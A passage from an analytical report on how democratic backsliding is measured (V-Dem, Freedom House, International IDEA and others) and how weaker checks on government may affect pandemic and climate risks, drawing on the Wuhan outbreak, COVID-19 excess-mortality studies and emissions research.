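| 2018 | 0.77 | −0.01 | Total fall of 0.03, too small to count |
| 2019 | 0.77 | 0.00 | A pause, which does not end the episode |
| 2020 | 0.73 | −0.04 | Total fall of 0.07, still too small |
| 2021 | 0.69 | −0.04 | Total fall of 0.11, so the episode now counts |
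| 2022 | 0.68 | −0.01 | Total fall of 0.12 |
| 2023 | 0.72 | +0.04 | The rise ends the episode, with 2022 as its final year |

V-Dem would add this country to its list after 2021 and date the episode back to 2017, so a reader of the yearly reports would learn of the decline about four years late. The high threshold prevents false alarms from noisy scores but causes this delay. Counts for recent years therefore tend to grow afterwards. The total for 2021 has since risen to 50 countries, the highest on record, and the 44 for 2025 may rise too.

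The rule uses only E, which is a more serious limitation for the study of catastrophes. The invented country whose L fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would not appear on the list, because its electoral index did not change. Leaders who capture courts usually put pressure on the press and civil society too, which lowers E, so most of them qualify eventually. But the headline count is still a poor guide to how many countries are losing judicial and legislative checks.

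A shorter list of countries in democratic decline does not always mean recovery. Nord and colleagues point out that the episodes of decline in Russia and Turkey ended because both countries settled into stable autocracy and their scores stopped falling.

### Other organisations that score democracy

Several other organisations publish ratings. At Freedom House, an American group that campaigns for democracy, staff and outside analysts propose scores on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, then discuss them with advisers. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister company of *The Economist*, relies on in-house analysts and adds results from opinion polls. Unusually, it counts political culture and turnout as part of democracy, so a country can lose points if its citizens become apathetic.

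International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, mostly combines data that others have collected, and V-Dem is one of its main sources. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) lists three leading V-Dem researchers among the project's early advisers in its acknowledgements. When International IDEA and V-Dem both report a decline, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent studies would be.

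Bright Line Watch, a project run by American political scientists, covers only the United States but publishes results much faster. It surveys hundreds of scholars at American universities several times a year. Their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, more than a year before V-Dem published its scores for 2025.

| Source | Who scores | What they score | How fast |
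|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | About five outside experts per question | Hundreds of questions, combined into indices from 0 to 1 | Yearly, in March |
| Freedom House | Staff and outside analysts, with advisers | Political rights and civil liberties, out of 100 | Yearly, early in the year |
| International IDEA | Researchers who combine existing data | Representation, rights, rule of law and participation | Yearly report in September, with a monthly tracker of events |
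| EIU | In-house analysts, with opinion polls | 60 questions in five areas, out of 10 | Yearly |
| Bright Line Watch | Political scientists, plus samples of the public | American democracy only, out of 100 | Several times a year |

Some analysts record events instead of scoring institutions. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* describes a dataset that logs events, such as a leader's refusal to accept an election result, with the month and the source. Readers can check each entry, which they cannot do with an anonymous expert's score of 2 out of 4. However, the dataset includes a country only if its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) has fallen far enough since 2000, so it cannot be used to independently test whether V-Dem has correctly identified which countries are backsliding.

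### The 2026 readings

V-Dem's count of 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 is uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 13 of the democracies and eight of the autocracies in a "grey zone", so close to the dividing line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. The number of democracies could therefore be from 74 to 95. Autocracies are probably in the majority, but a few misclassified countries could reverse that.

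V-Dem's figures are clearer on the direction of change. In 2025, 44 countries with 41% of the world's people were becoming more autocratic, while only 18 countries were becoming more democratic. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom declined for the twentieth consecutive year in 2025, falling in 54 countries and rising in 35.

International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), published in September, has a calmer tone. It found that more countries declined than advanced for the eleventh year in a row, but that 81% of all indicators across all countries did not change. Decline affects a minority of institutions in a minority of countries, but where there is change, decline is much more common than improvement. The worst-affected areas included freedom of expression, the press and the effectiveness of parliaments.

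The organisations disagree much more about the United States. Its LDI fell from about 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. In its news release, the V-Dem Institute reported this as a 24% fall that took the country from 20th to 51st place among 179. Freedom House lowered the country's score by 3 points out of 100. On a 0-to-100 scale, V-Dem's fall would be 18 points, six times as large, though the two scales are not strictly comparable.

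Part of the gap comes from the formulas. Freedom House adds up its questions, so a one-step fall on three of them lowers the total by three points, whereas V-Dem multiplies. V-Dem's score for American freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 between 2023 and 2025, which lowered E, and its score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025 alone, which lowered L. These two losses compounded in the LDI. The rest of the gap presumably reflects different judgements about the same events. Both organisations think that American checks weakened in 2025, but a risk estimate that depended on how quickly they weakened would need a very wide range.

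The American score for 2025 also omits any change in election quality since 2024, because V-Dem carries over its experts' ratings of elections until a country next holds national ones. The November 2026 midterms will count in the next round of scores and could move the LDI in either direction.

### Counting countries or counting people

The world was about as democratic in 2025 as in 1995, measured by the average LDI score across countries. When Nord and colleagues weight the same scores by population, the 2025 average is back at its 1978 level. The unweighted average counts India and Timor-Leste equally, although India has about a thousand times as many people.

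The country average and the population-weighted average can move in opposite directions. For example, if nine countries with a million people each gain 0.05 on the index and one country with 100 million people loses 0.20, the country average rises by 0.025, while the population-weighted average falls by 0.18.

The average level of democracy across countries has fallen by 10% from its peak. Weighted by population, the average has fallen further, by 30% from its peak, because several of the most populous countries have declined, above all India and now the United States. Weighted by the size of each economy, it has fallen by more than 36% since 2000 and is at its lowest level in over 50 years.

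Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, so the number of people who enjoy it matters. For catastrophic risk, the best choice depends on the hazard. A new disease can first appear in a small country whose officials hide it, so for outbreaks each government deserves attention whatever its population. Few countries have nuclear weapons, large emissions or companies that build the most advanced AI. For those hazards the economy-weighted figure is more suitable, though examining those few countries individually would be better still.

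### The dispute over expert judgement

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether a global decline had happened. They collected measures that require little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, how large the winners' margins are and whether leaders respect term limits. If leaders around the world were tilting elections in their favour, they should be losing less often, but Little and Meng found no such drop. Their objective measures as a whole showed little democratic decline over the previous decade.

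Little and Meng considered two explanations for the lower expert scores. Leaders might have switched to subtler ways of undermining democracy that only an expert would notice. Or experts might have become stricter after years of news about democracy in crisis, giving a 2 to conduct that would once have earned a 3. Little and Meng thought the second explanation was simpler, though they could not rule out the first.

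V-Dem's statistical model offers only limited protection against changes in experts' standards over time. It can detect that one expert is stricter than another because they rate the same cases differently. If both become stricter in the same year, the difference between them may not change, and the model's estimates will tend to show a decline in the country's democracy. V-Dem also compares newer experts with long-serving ones over the years that both have rated, and adjusts for the difference, but this does not help if everyone's standards have shifted together.

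Carl Henrik Knutsen and nine colleagues, most of whom work on V-Dem, replied in the same journal. They argued that the objective measures cover only a narrow part of democracy and leave out most of what backsliding leaders do. They also found little evidence of changing standards in V-Dem's own data.

Hungary illustrates their first point. A record of election results from 2010 to 2022 would show one party winning four times in a row, which also happens in healthy democracies when a government is popular. It would leave out the courts, the prosecutor and the broadcasters. The 2026 election gives Little and Meng some support. V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and less than four months later voters removed the government by a wide margin. The label was not necessarily wrong, since an electoral autocracy can lose an election, but anyone who took it to mean that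 voters had no real choice was mistaken.

The pattern of V-Dem's scores is also evidence against the idea that experts have become more pessimistic in general. Such experts should lower nearly all their scores, but between 2015 and 2025 the scores for freedom of expression fell substantially in 44 countries and rose in 11, while most countries saw neither change. Experts may still have become stricter only about countries and institutions in the news, with the United States the most obvious candidate. Coppedge and colleagues found that experts rate their own countries more harshly than outsiders do. V-Dem's model allows for this, but the finding shows that an expert's position can affect their ratings.

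The evidence best supports a real decline in a limited number of countries, many of them large, but the average size of the decline is uncertain. Laws that pack a court or close a university are a matter of public record, regardless of how pessimistic the experts who rate them are. The uncertainty affects some research more than others. The difference in scores between Denmark and Eritrea is too large for any plausible shift in experts' standards to explain. However, the most direct evidence on backsliding comes from changes of 0.1 or 0.2 within a single country, and a modest shift in standards could account for much of a change that small.

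### Indicators that bear on catastrophe

Broad democracy indices combine many measures, so researchers on catastrophic risk have reason to follow a few of them separately. The most relevant measure conditions that affect whether a government hears about a danger and whether anyone can stop it from making a grave mistake.

Legislative constraints are the first measure to check when assessing whether a leader can be stopped. Experts judge, among other things, how likely the legislature is to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. The US score on this question fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Nord and colleagues found that legislative constraints as a whole had weakened substantially in 21 countries since 2015 and strengthened in four. Judicial constraints depend on whether courts are independent and whether the government obeys them. The US score for judicial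 constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84, so a reader who looked only at the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) would miss that most of the damage to checks and balances was in Congress.

Freedom of expression affects how soon bad news becomes public. Official censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries in the decade to 2025, and self-censorship by journalists worsened in 39. The self-censorship figure may matter more for early warning, because when a reporter drops a story about illness in a village, there is no banned article to count.

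Academic freedom matters because scientists are often the first to recognise an unfamiliar danger. V-Dem's measure of academic and cultural expression fell in 41 countries over the same period. A separate Academic Freedom Index, which V-Dem produces with researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, also covers the freedom to choose research topics, exchange findings with colleagues abroad and run a university without political direction. It provides little information about scientists in government laboratories and health agencies, who may be under more pressure than professors.

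The LDI does not directly measure personalist rule, so researchers have built their own measures. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz scored autocracies on questions such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and chooses senior officials for their loyalty. *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), by Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, applied the idea to democracies. It used only information from before a leader took office to judge whether the ruling party existed mainly to advance that leader's career, and found that democracies under such parties were more likely to backslide. Personalism is therefore one of the few warning signs that voters and foreign governments can see before any institution has weakened.

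*How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, found that democracies with strong judicial constraints were better able to resist autocratization. Democratic decline was less likely to begin in richer countries, but once it had begun, wealth was no longer associated with avoiding a breakdown of democracy.

### Forecasting the next decline

Some researchers use such signs to make forecasts. In 2019 Richard Morgan, Andreas Beger and Adam Glynn published a V-Dem model that estimated each country's chance of dropping into a lower regime category within two years. V-Dem's yearly reports also include a watchlist of countries that may soon qualify for an episode of democratization or autocratization.

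Forecasts like these are hard to make useful because new declines are rare. V-Dem identified 10 new autocratizing countries in 2025, out of about 180. If a model had flagged 30 countries in advance and caught eight of the 10, that would be impressive, but 22 of its 30 warnings would have been false alarms. It would have classified about 87% of countries correctly, compared with about 94% for a model that flagged no countries at all. It is therefore better to judge these models by how many real declines they catch for a given number of false alarms than by overall accuracy, which is misleading. Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on what people do with a warning. Sending election observers to 30 countries is affordable, but cutting off aid to all of them would do a great deal of harm.

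Bright Line Watch regularly asks scholars how likely various damaging events are in the United States. When it checked past answers, it found that the scholars had tended to overestimate the chances. That tendency is consistent with Little and Meng's suspicion that experts have become too gloomy, though predicting events is a different task from rating institutions.

Recoveries may be just as hard to foresee. V-Dem's 2025 report put Guatemala on its watchlist as a possible democratizer, and the country qualified as one the following year. But the same report still listed Mauritius as autocratizing, although voters had replaced its government in November 2024. A year later, Mauritius had the largest improvement of any country reversing a decline.

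## Pandemics

Pandemics are one of the few global hazards for which researchers have studied the effects of democratic decline itself, as well as differences between democracies and autocracies. Most of this research concerns ordinary health care or COVID-19, which killed a few of every thousand people it infected. An engineered disease could be far deadlier, and there is much less evidence on how governments handle that danger.

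### What weaker checks change during an outbreak

Outbreak detection starts when a doctor or laboratory notices an unusual illness. It depends mainly on state capacity, especially trained staff, working clinics and the right tests. Democratic checks matter indirectly, because a government that does not fear losing an election can neglect its clinics for longer.

Outbreak reporting depends more directly on checks on government. A local official who reveals an outbreak may drive away trade and tourists or lose a promotion, and will look foolish if the disease turns out to be minor. A free press makes officials less tempted to keep quiet about outbreaks, as it does with other bad news.

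Weaker checks on executive power have mixed effects on pandemic response. A leader whom no court or legislature can stop may lock down a city quickly, but may also refuse to act.

Police can close restaurants more easily than they can make people tell contact tracers the truth or accept a vaccine. Surveys in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo during Ebola outbreaks found that people who trusted the government were more likely to follow its health advice. A government caught hiding bad news may lose that trust when it needs people to cooperate.

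Recovery includes restoring normal health care and finding out what went wrong. Templin, Dieleman and colleagues found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to maintain universal health coverage through a recession. Independent investigations are also easier where governments cannot block them. In November 2025 Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the government had done "too little, too late", and estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

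### Suppressed reports in Wuhan

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how reporting can fail after an outbreak has been detected. Most of the dates below come from two 2020 Associated Press investigations, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* and *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*, which were based on internal documents, recordings and interviews. *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan* (Li, Cui and Zhang, 2020) is the source for the doctors' first warnings, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) is the source for the closure of a Beijing scientist's laboratory.

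| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2019 | Zhang Jixian, a Wuhan doctor who had worked on the 2003 SARS outbreak, sees unusual lung scans from an elderly couple |
| 27 December | A private laboratory has pieced together most of the virus's genome; it alerts Wuhan officials |
| 30 December | The doctor Li Wenliang warns an online chat group about seven patients with positive SARS tests; the authorities later reprimand him |
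| 2 January 2020 | State television reports the punishment of eight doctors for "rumor-mongering"; the Wuhan Institute of Virology has decoded the full genome |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission forbids laboratories to publish on the virus without permission |
| 5–17 January | China's national disease control centre registers no new cases from local officials, while hundreds of patients arrive at hospitals |
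| 6 January | Health officials close the laboratory of a Beijing scientist who had sequenced the virus |
| 11 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai publishes the genome ahead of the authorities; government laboratories follow the next day |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first case outside China |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission privately tells provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic |
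| 15 January | A senior disease control official says on television that the risk of sustained human-to-human spread is low |
| 20 January | President Xi Jinping comments publicly for the first time, and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | The government locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares a global emergency |

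After SARS, China had built an online system that let hospitals report directly to the national authorities. But Wuhan officials made medical staff go through their supervisors first, and would confirm a case only after a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced a sample. In five briefings before 11 January, the city's health commission denied that any medical worker had caught the disease, according to *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*. The mayor later said that he could disclose information only with authorisation.

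The delay was harmful because the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton later estimated that if China had acted a week earlier, it would have had about 66% fewer cases by the end of February. Acting earlier might have slowed the pandemic without preventing it, since people without symptoms could spread the virus.

Some of the delay had more innocent causes. The experts whom Beijing sent to Wuhan looked mainly for severe pneumonia in people who had visited one seafood market, so they missed other patients. Ray Yip, who once ran the China office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought that waiting until 20 January to sound the alarm was "not an unreasonable delay". It is also unclear whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Democratic governments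 then wasted much of the time the warning gave them, which in the United States was nearly two months.

China has never been a democracy, so the Wuhan outbreak is not a case of democratic backsliding. However, the political scientist Daniel Mattingly, quoted by the Associated Press, argued that growing repression under Xi had made local officials more reluctant to pass on bad news. If he is right, the case is some evidence about the effects of a government becoming more repressive, as well as about autocracy.

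### Health care after democratic decline

The most direct evidence on democratic decline comes from *Autocratisation and universal health coverage* (Wigley, Dieleman and colleagues, 2020), which compared 17 countries that began to autocratize between 2000 and 2010 with 119 that did not autocratize at any point from 1989 to 2019. All 17 were poor or middle-income, and 11 were democracies when the decline began.

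Wigley and colleagues built a "synthetic" Philippines to estimate how the country would have fared with stronger institutions. They identified health trends that the 119 comparison countries shared, found the mix of trends that best matched the Philippines' record before its decline, and projected that mix forward. The gap between the projection and the real record is the estimated effect. They tested the method's reliability by treating each comparison country as if it had autocratized and checking how well the method predicted its real record.

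Ten years after the decline began, the 17 countries were doing worse than their synthetic versions on all three measures:

- A five-year-old could expect to live another 66.1 years on average, instead of 66.9. The gap is about 10 months.
- An index of how many people get effective health care stood at 47.6 out of 100, instead of 51.1.
- Patients paid more of their own money for care than the model predicted.

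Between 13 and 15 of the 17 countries did worse than predicted, depending on the measure. The main exceptions were Nepal, Bangladesh and Liberia, where democracy soon recovered to a higher level than before. This is consistent with democratic decline causing the worse outcomes, and suggests that a quick recovery can limit the harm.

Wigley and colleagues allowed for wars, natural disasters, recessions and migration, but they could not rule out other events that coincided with the decline. The gaps were already statistically significant after one year, which is surprisingly fast for a change in health systems. Some of the countries may have had other problems that damaged both their health care and their democracy.

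The findings also provide little direct evidence about pandemics, because the life expectancy figures exclude deaths from epidemics. Worse health care could still make a country more vulnerable to one, but COVID-19 provides little support for that link.

### Democracy, trust and COVID-19

In *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019) studied 170 countries and measured each one's "democratic experience" by adding up its yearly democracy scores since 1900, with older years counting slightly less. In a separate test of 15 countries that became democracies, adult life expectancy after ten years was 3% higher than the synthetic-control estimate for the same countries had they stayed autocratic.

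The benefits varied greatly by disease. Democratic experience accounted for 22% of the variation in deaths from heart disease and strokes within countries over time, and 17% for tuberculosis, but only 3% for HIV and 4% for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. Bollyky and colleagues suggest this is because foreign donors pay for much of the fight against HIV and malaria, even in autocracies, whereas heart disease and tuberculosis need long treatment from a country's own health system. Free and fair elections seemed to matter most. When they removed elections from the democracy measure, its link with deaths from these causes was no longer statistically significant, but removing freedom of expression made little difference.

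A new pandemic differs from heart disease in most of these respects. It spreads quickly, and free expression may matter much more for such an outbreak than for chronic illness.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared COVID-19 infection rates and the share of infected people who died across 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting both outcomes for conditions such as age, altitude and income, it tested whether they were associated with 28 characteristics of governments, health systems and societies. Electoral democracy had no statistically significant association with either outcome. Neither did the best-known measures of pandemic preparedness, or the health coverage index on which autocratizing countries had fallen behind.

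Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government, and especially where they trusted each other. If trust were the cause, raising it everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13% for trust in government and 40% for trust in other people. Less corruption was also associated with fewer infections, but more weakly. Neither form of trust nor corruption was associated with the share of infected people who died.

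The result for democracy does not rule out a modest or indirect effect, because the researchers tested each characteristic separately and set a strict threshold for significance. A prosecutor controlled by the government, for example, might allow corruption to grow, which might then reduce trust. But no one has shown that backsliding raised COVID-19 infections in this way, and some countries have had low trust for generations under democratic governments.

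### Why reported deaths mislead

Early comparisons of COVID-19 deaths often favoured autocracies, but they relied on government figures. A government can lower its reported toll without fabricating data, for instance by counting only people who tested positive and died in hospital.

Excess mortality avoids much of this problem. It is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. If a country usually has 10,000 deaths in January and has 13,000 during the pandemic, its excess is 3,000, even if it reported only 1,000 deaths from COVID-19.

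Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared reported COVID-19 death rates with excess mortality from March 2020 to December 2021. More democratic countries had higher reported death rates. In the 93 countries with usable records of all deaths, excess mortality was lower in more democratic countries, though the evidence for this was weak. When they added 65 countries for which WHO had only modelled estimates, they found no clear difference.

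The difference between autocracies and democracies was much clearer in the gap between excess and reported deaths. The most autocratic countries left about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people unreported each month than the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million, that is more than 6,000 additional unreported deaths a month.

Not all of these missing deaths are evidence of lying. Overwhelmed hospitals cause extra deaths from other illnesses, and weak administrations fail to record what people died of. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that countries with more effective governments had more complete data. The gap remained after Neumayer and Plümper adjusted for government effectiveness. They could not prove intent in most cases, but made an exception for Belarus, which never reported more than 11 deaths a day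 before 18 August 2021. Their list of likely manipulators also includes Serbia, and Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths. Both countries had been democracies earlier in the century, so the problem was probably not confined to long-standing dictatorships.

*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger advantage for democracies. Across 80 countries in 2020, those with higher democracy scores tended to have lower excess mortality. But only 10 of the 80 were authoritarian, and the strongest link was with political culture, which has more to do with citizens' attitudes than with courts or legislatures. That link may reflect the same kind of trust that was associated with fewer infections.

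### China's low early toll and its exit from zero-COVID

China after January 2020 is the strongest example for those who think autocracies handle pandemics better. It isolated Wuhan for 76 days, tested whole cities and kept its borders nearly closed. By the end of 2020 it had reported fewer than 5,000 COVID-19 deaths, compared with about 350,000 in the United States. False reporting cannot explain most of that difference. Jiangmei Liu and colleagues found that total deaths in the first three months of 2020 were 56% above normal in Wuhan but slightly below normal in the rest of the country.

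This "zero-COVID" policy became harder to sustain when the more infectious Omicron variant arrived. After protests in several cities in November 2022, the government dropped most restrictions on 7 December, at the start of winter. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the following five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues used internet searches and obituaries from Chinese universities to estimate about 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million.

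Even so, the central estimate is about 1,300 deaths per million people, less than half the American COVID-19 death rate up to the end of 2022. Zero-COVID probably saved millions of lives, and the badly prepared exit did not cancel that out. The lockdowns also caused hardship that these figures do not include.

But China's success does not show that removing checks helps. New Zealand, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea also kept early deaths very low, and their governments remained answerable to voters. New Zealand vaccinated most of its older people before it let the virus spread, and had very little excess mortality over the whole pandemic. Being an island helped, but its elections and courts did not stop it from closing the border. Neumayer and Plümper caution that neither China's record nor New Zealand's is representative of its type of regime.

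Backsliding also frees a leader from checks without providing China's capacity to test a city in days, and the leader may use that freedom to do nothing. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed COVID-19 as "a little cold" and opposed lockdowns, but the courts limited his control over the response. In April 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that states and cities could impose their own restrictions. When the health ministry stopped publishing cumulative deaths that June, a judge ordered it to resume. Even with these rulings, about 700,000 people in Brazil died of COVID-19.

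### Engineered pandemics

Checks on government power matter even before an engineered disease infects anyone, because they affect whether outsiders can learn about dangerous research and stop it. In the best-documented failure, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) accidentally released anthrax spores into the air in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

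The Soviet government kept to the meat story for the rest of its existence. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and the biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city to investigate. They found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day, which contaminated meat could not explain. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the accident could not have started a pandemic. But the programme also worked on smallpox and plague. It employed tens of thousands of people and grew after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

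Democracies have run secret programmes too. The United States developed biological weapons from 1943 until President Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco, and the public did not find out until 1976. Democracies have also had serious accidents. Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, was the last person known to have died of smallpox. She was infected in 1978 in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and a government inquiry published its criticism of the laboratory within two years.

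These cases suggest that checks on government make public exposure more likely, but that military secrecy can defeat those checks for decades. They provide little evidence on backsliding, because the Soviet Union was never a democracy. But a backsliding government with advanced laboratories could silence the inspectors, journalists and staff who would report an accident. Openness also carries risks, since published research can help someone make a weapon, and AI may make that easier.

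Secrecy can also prevent people from learning how a pandemic began. Most scientists who study the question think COVID-19 spread naturally from animals, but WHO's advisers said in June 2025 that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data they needed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that China closed laboratories and barred some researchers from leaving the country. Whatever the origin, this secrecy makes it harder to prevent a similar pandemic.

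### American health policy since 2025

Several recent decisions by the US government could make the world less prepared for a pandemic, but not all of them make that government harder to constrain or replace.

The US withdrawal from WHO was mostly an ordinary policy choice. President Trump gave notice on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. He argued that WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and deferred to China. That complaint has some basis, since WHO publicly praised China's openness while its officials privately complained about missing data. However, the Associated Press concluded that China had withheld information from WHO. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, and a later president could apply to rejoin. WHO lost its largest funder, and the exchange of information about outbreaks may slow,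 but these effects don't depend on the state of American courts and elections.

In August 2025, the US government decided to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many scientists objected that mRNA is among the fastest ways to make a vaccine against a new virus. An elected government is entitled to make that judgement, even if it turns out to be a grave mistake.

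Changes to expert advice are closer to backsliding. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines, citing conflicts of interest, and chose their replacements himself. In August the White House fired Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, less than a month after she took office. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve vaccine recommendations in advance, which he denied. Both dismissals may have been within the administration's powers, but if Monarez's account is right, she was fired for insisting on evidence, and other officials will have noticed that.

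The closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, more directly weakened Congress's check on the president. Congress had established USAID in law as a separate agency, but the administration shut it down in 2025 without Congress voting to abolish it. USAID had paid for disease surveillance in many poor countries, so weaker limits on the president probably did weaken defences against outbreaks in this case, although Congress could have made similar cuts itself.

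Other governments have meanwhile tried to strengthen international rules. WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September countries were still discussing what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen, and which laboratories and databases should take part. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

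A finished annex could make it harder for a government to hold back a pathogen's genome for nine days, as China did in January 2020. But WHO would still be unable to order a country to act and would depend on doctors and local officials being willing to report the first cases.

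## Climate change

Climate change is a hard test for the claim that checks on government reduce catastrophic risk. Elections and a free press seem to help most with dangers that people can see developing. But most of the harm from today's emissions will come after the politicians who allowed them have left office, and much of it will fall on people abroad who cannot vote against those politicians. International IDEA's *Climate Change and Democracy* lists the long delays, and the mismatch between a global problem and national governments, among the features that make climate change difficult to solve.

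### Promises, emissions and protection

Research on democracy and climate often mixes three outcomes: what governments promise or enact, how much their countries emit, and how well they protect people from heat, floods and storms. Weaker checks on government power could affect each differently.

Governments promise more action on climate change when journalists, scientists and campaigners can put it on the agenda and parties have to compete for votes. But promises are easy to make, and a leader who has silenced campaigners at home may still sign a treaty to please foreign governments.

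Emissions depend more on enforcement, which requires honest inspectors and courts that companies cannot bribe. They also depend on economic growth and on whether the country has coal, which courts do not control. Checks on executive power can also slow climate action. In 2022, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources without clearer permission from Congress.

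Democratic checks probably matter most for protection against climate disasters, because a flood wall benefits the voters who pay for it. In a 2005 study of 73 countries, the economist Matthew Kahn found that democracies suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. Myanmar's military government held up foreign aid for weeks after Cyclone Nargis, which killed about 138,000 people there in 2008. State capacity can matter more than democratic checks, though. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. The country then built shelters and a warning system. Bangladesh was an electoral autocracy by the time Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, but the storm killed only a few dozen people there.

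### What democracies promise and what they emit

Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, compared commitments and emissions in 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They scored commitment by whether and how quickly a government ratified the UN climate treaties, and whether it filed its reports and paid its dues on time. Canada's level of democracy was associated with a commitment score about 19 points higher, out of 100, than China's. On a similar scale for low emissions per head, the difference was only 6 points. Democracy was not clearly linked to whether emissions were rising or falling, and rich democracies had an especially wide gap between their commitments and their emissions. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011.

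In *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus*, Lindvall and Karlsson (2024) reviewed 72 studies and concluded that democracies adopt more climate policies and laws than autocracies, but that the evidence that they have lower emissions is weak. Growth, the energy mix, inequality and corruption mattered more than the level of democracy. None of the studies showed autocracies doing better.

Corruption may explain part of the gap between promises and results. Even under a good law, an inspector can take a bribe to under-report a factory's emissions. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, Povitkina (2018) studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011, controlling for income, trade, oil production and other differences. Among countries with little corruption, the more democratic ones emitted less carbon dioxide per head. Her estimates imply that in a country scoring 8 out of 10 for clean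 government, each extra point out of 10 for democracy is associated with about 12% lower emissions. About two-thirds of the sample scored below about 6 for clean government, roughly Slovakia's level, and she found no clear link between democracy and emissions in that group.

Povitkina also followed countries over time, which is closer to the question of backsliding. When a country's democracy score rose by one point, its emissions per head tended to be about 3% lower the next year, though only when corruption was no worse than usual for that country. One point on her scale matches V-Dem's 0.10 threshold for an episode of autocratization. If losing democracy reverses the effect of gaining it, an episode of that size would raise emissions per head by about 3%. That is a big assumption, because wind farms and other low-carbon infrastructure can keep running after democracy declines.

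Backsliding could still raise emissions through corruption, since leaders who control prosecutors can protect allies who pollute. Sundström, Harring and colleagues reviewed 200 studies and found that corruption increases emissions and deforestation (*The Impact of Corruption on Climate Change Mitigation*, 2024).

### Populist and backsliding governments

Many of the elected leaders who weaken checks on their power are populists, who present politics as a struggle between a good people and a corrupt elite. Studies of populists in office are therefore useful indirect evidence about backsliding, although a populist can govern without weakening the courts.

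In *Populism and Environmental Performance*, Böhmelt measured populism using ratings of leaders' speeches in 66 countries between 1994 and 2016. A one-point rise on the two-point populism scale was associated with about 13% higher carbon dioxide emissions per person. He suggests this may be because populists reject climate policy as a project of the elite and weaken the checks that would stop them from repealing it. He acknowledges that the same checks also make ambitious climate laws harder to pass. Much of his evidence comes from comparing leaders across countries, so other national differences could explain some of the association.

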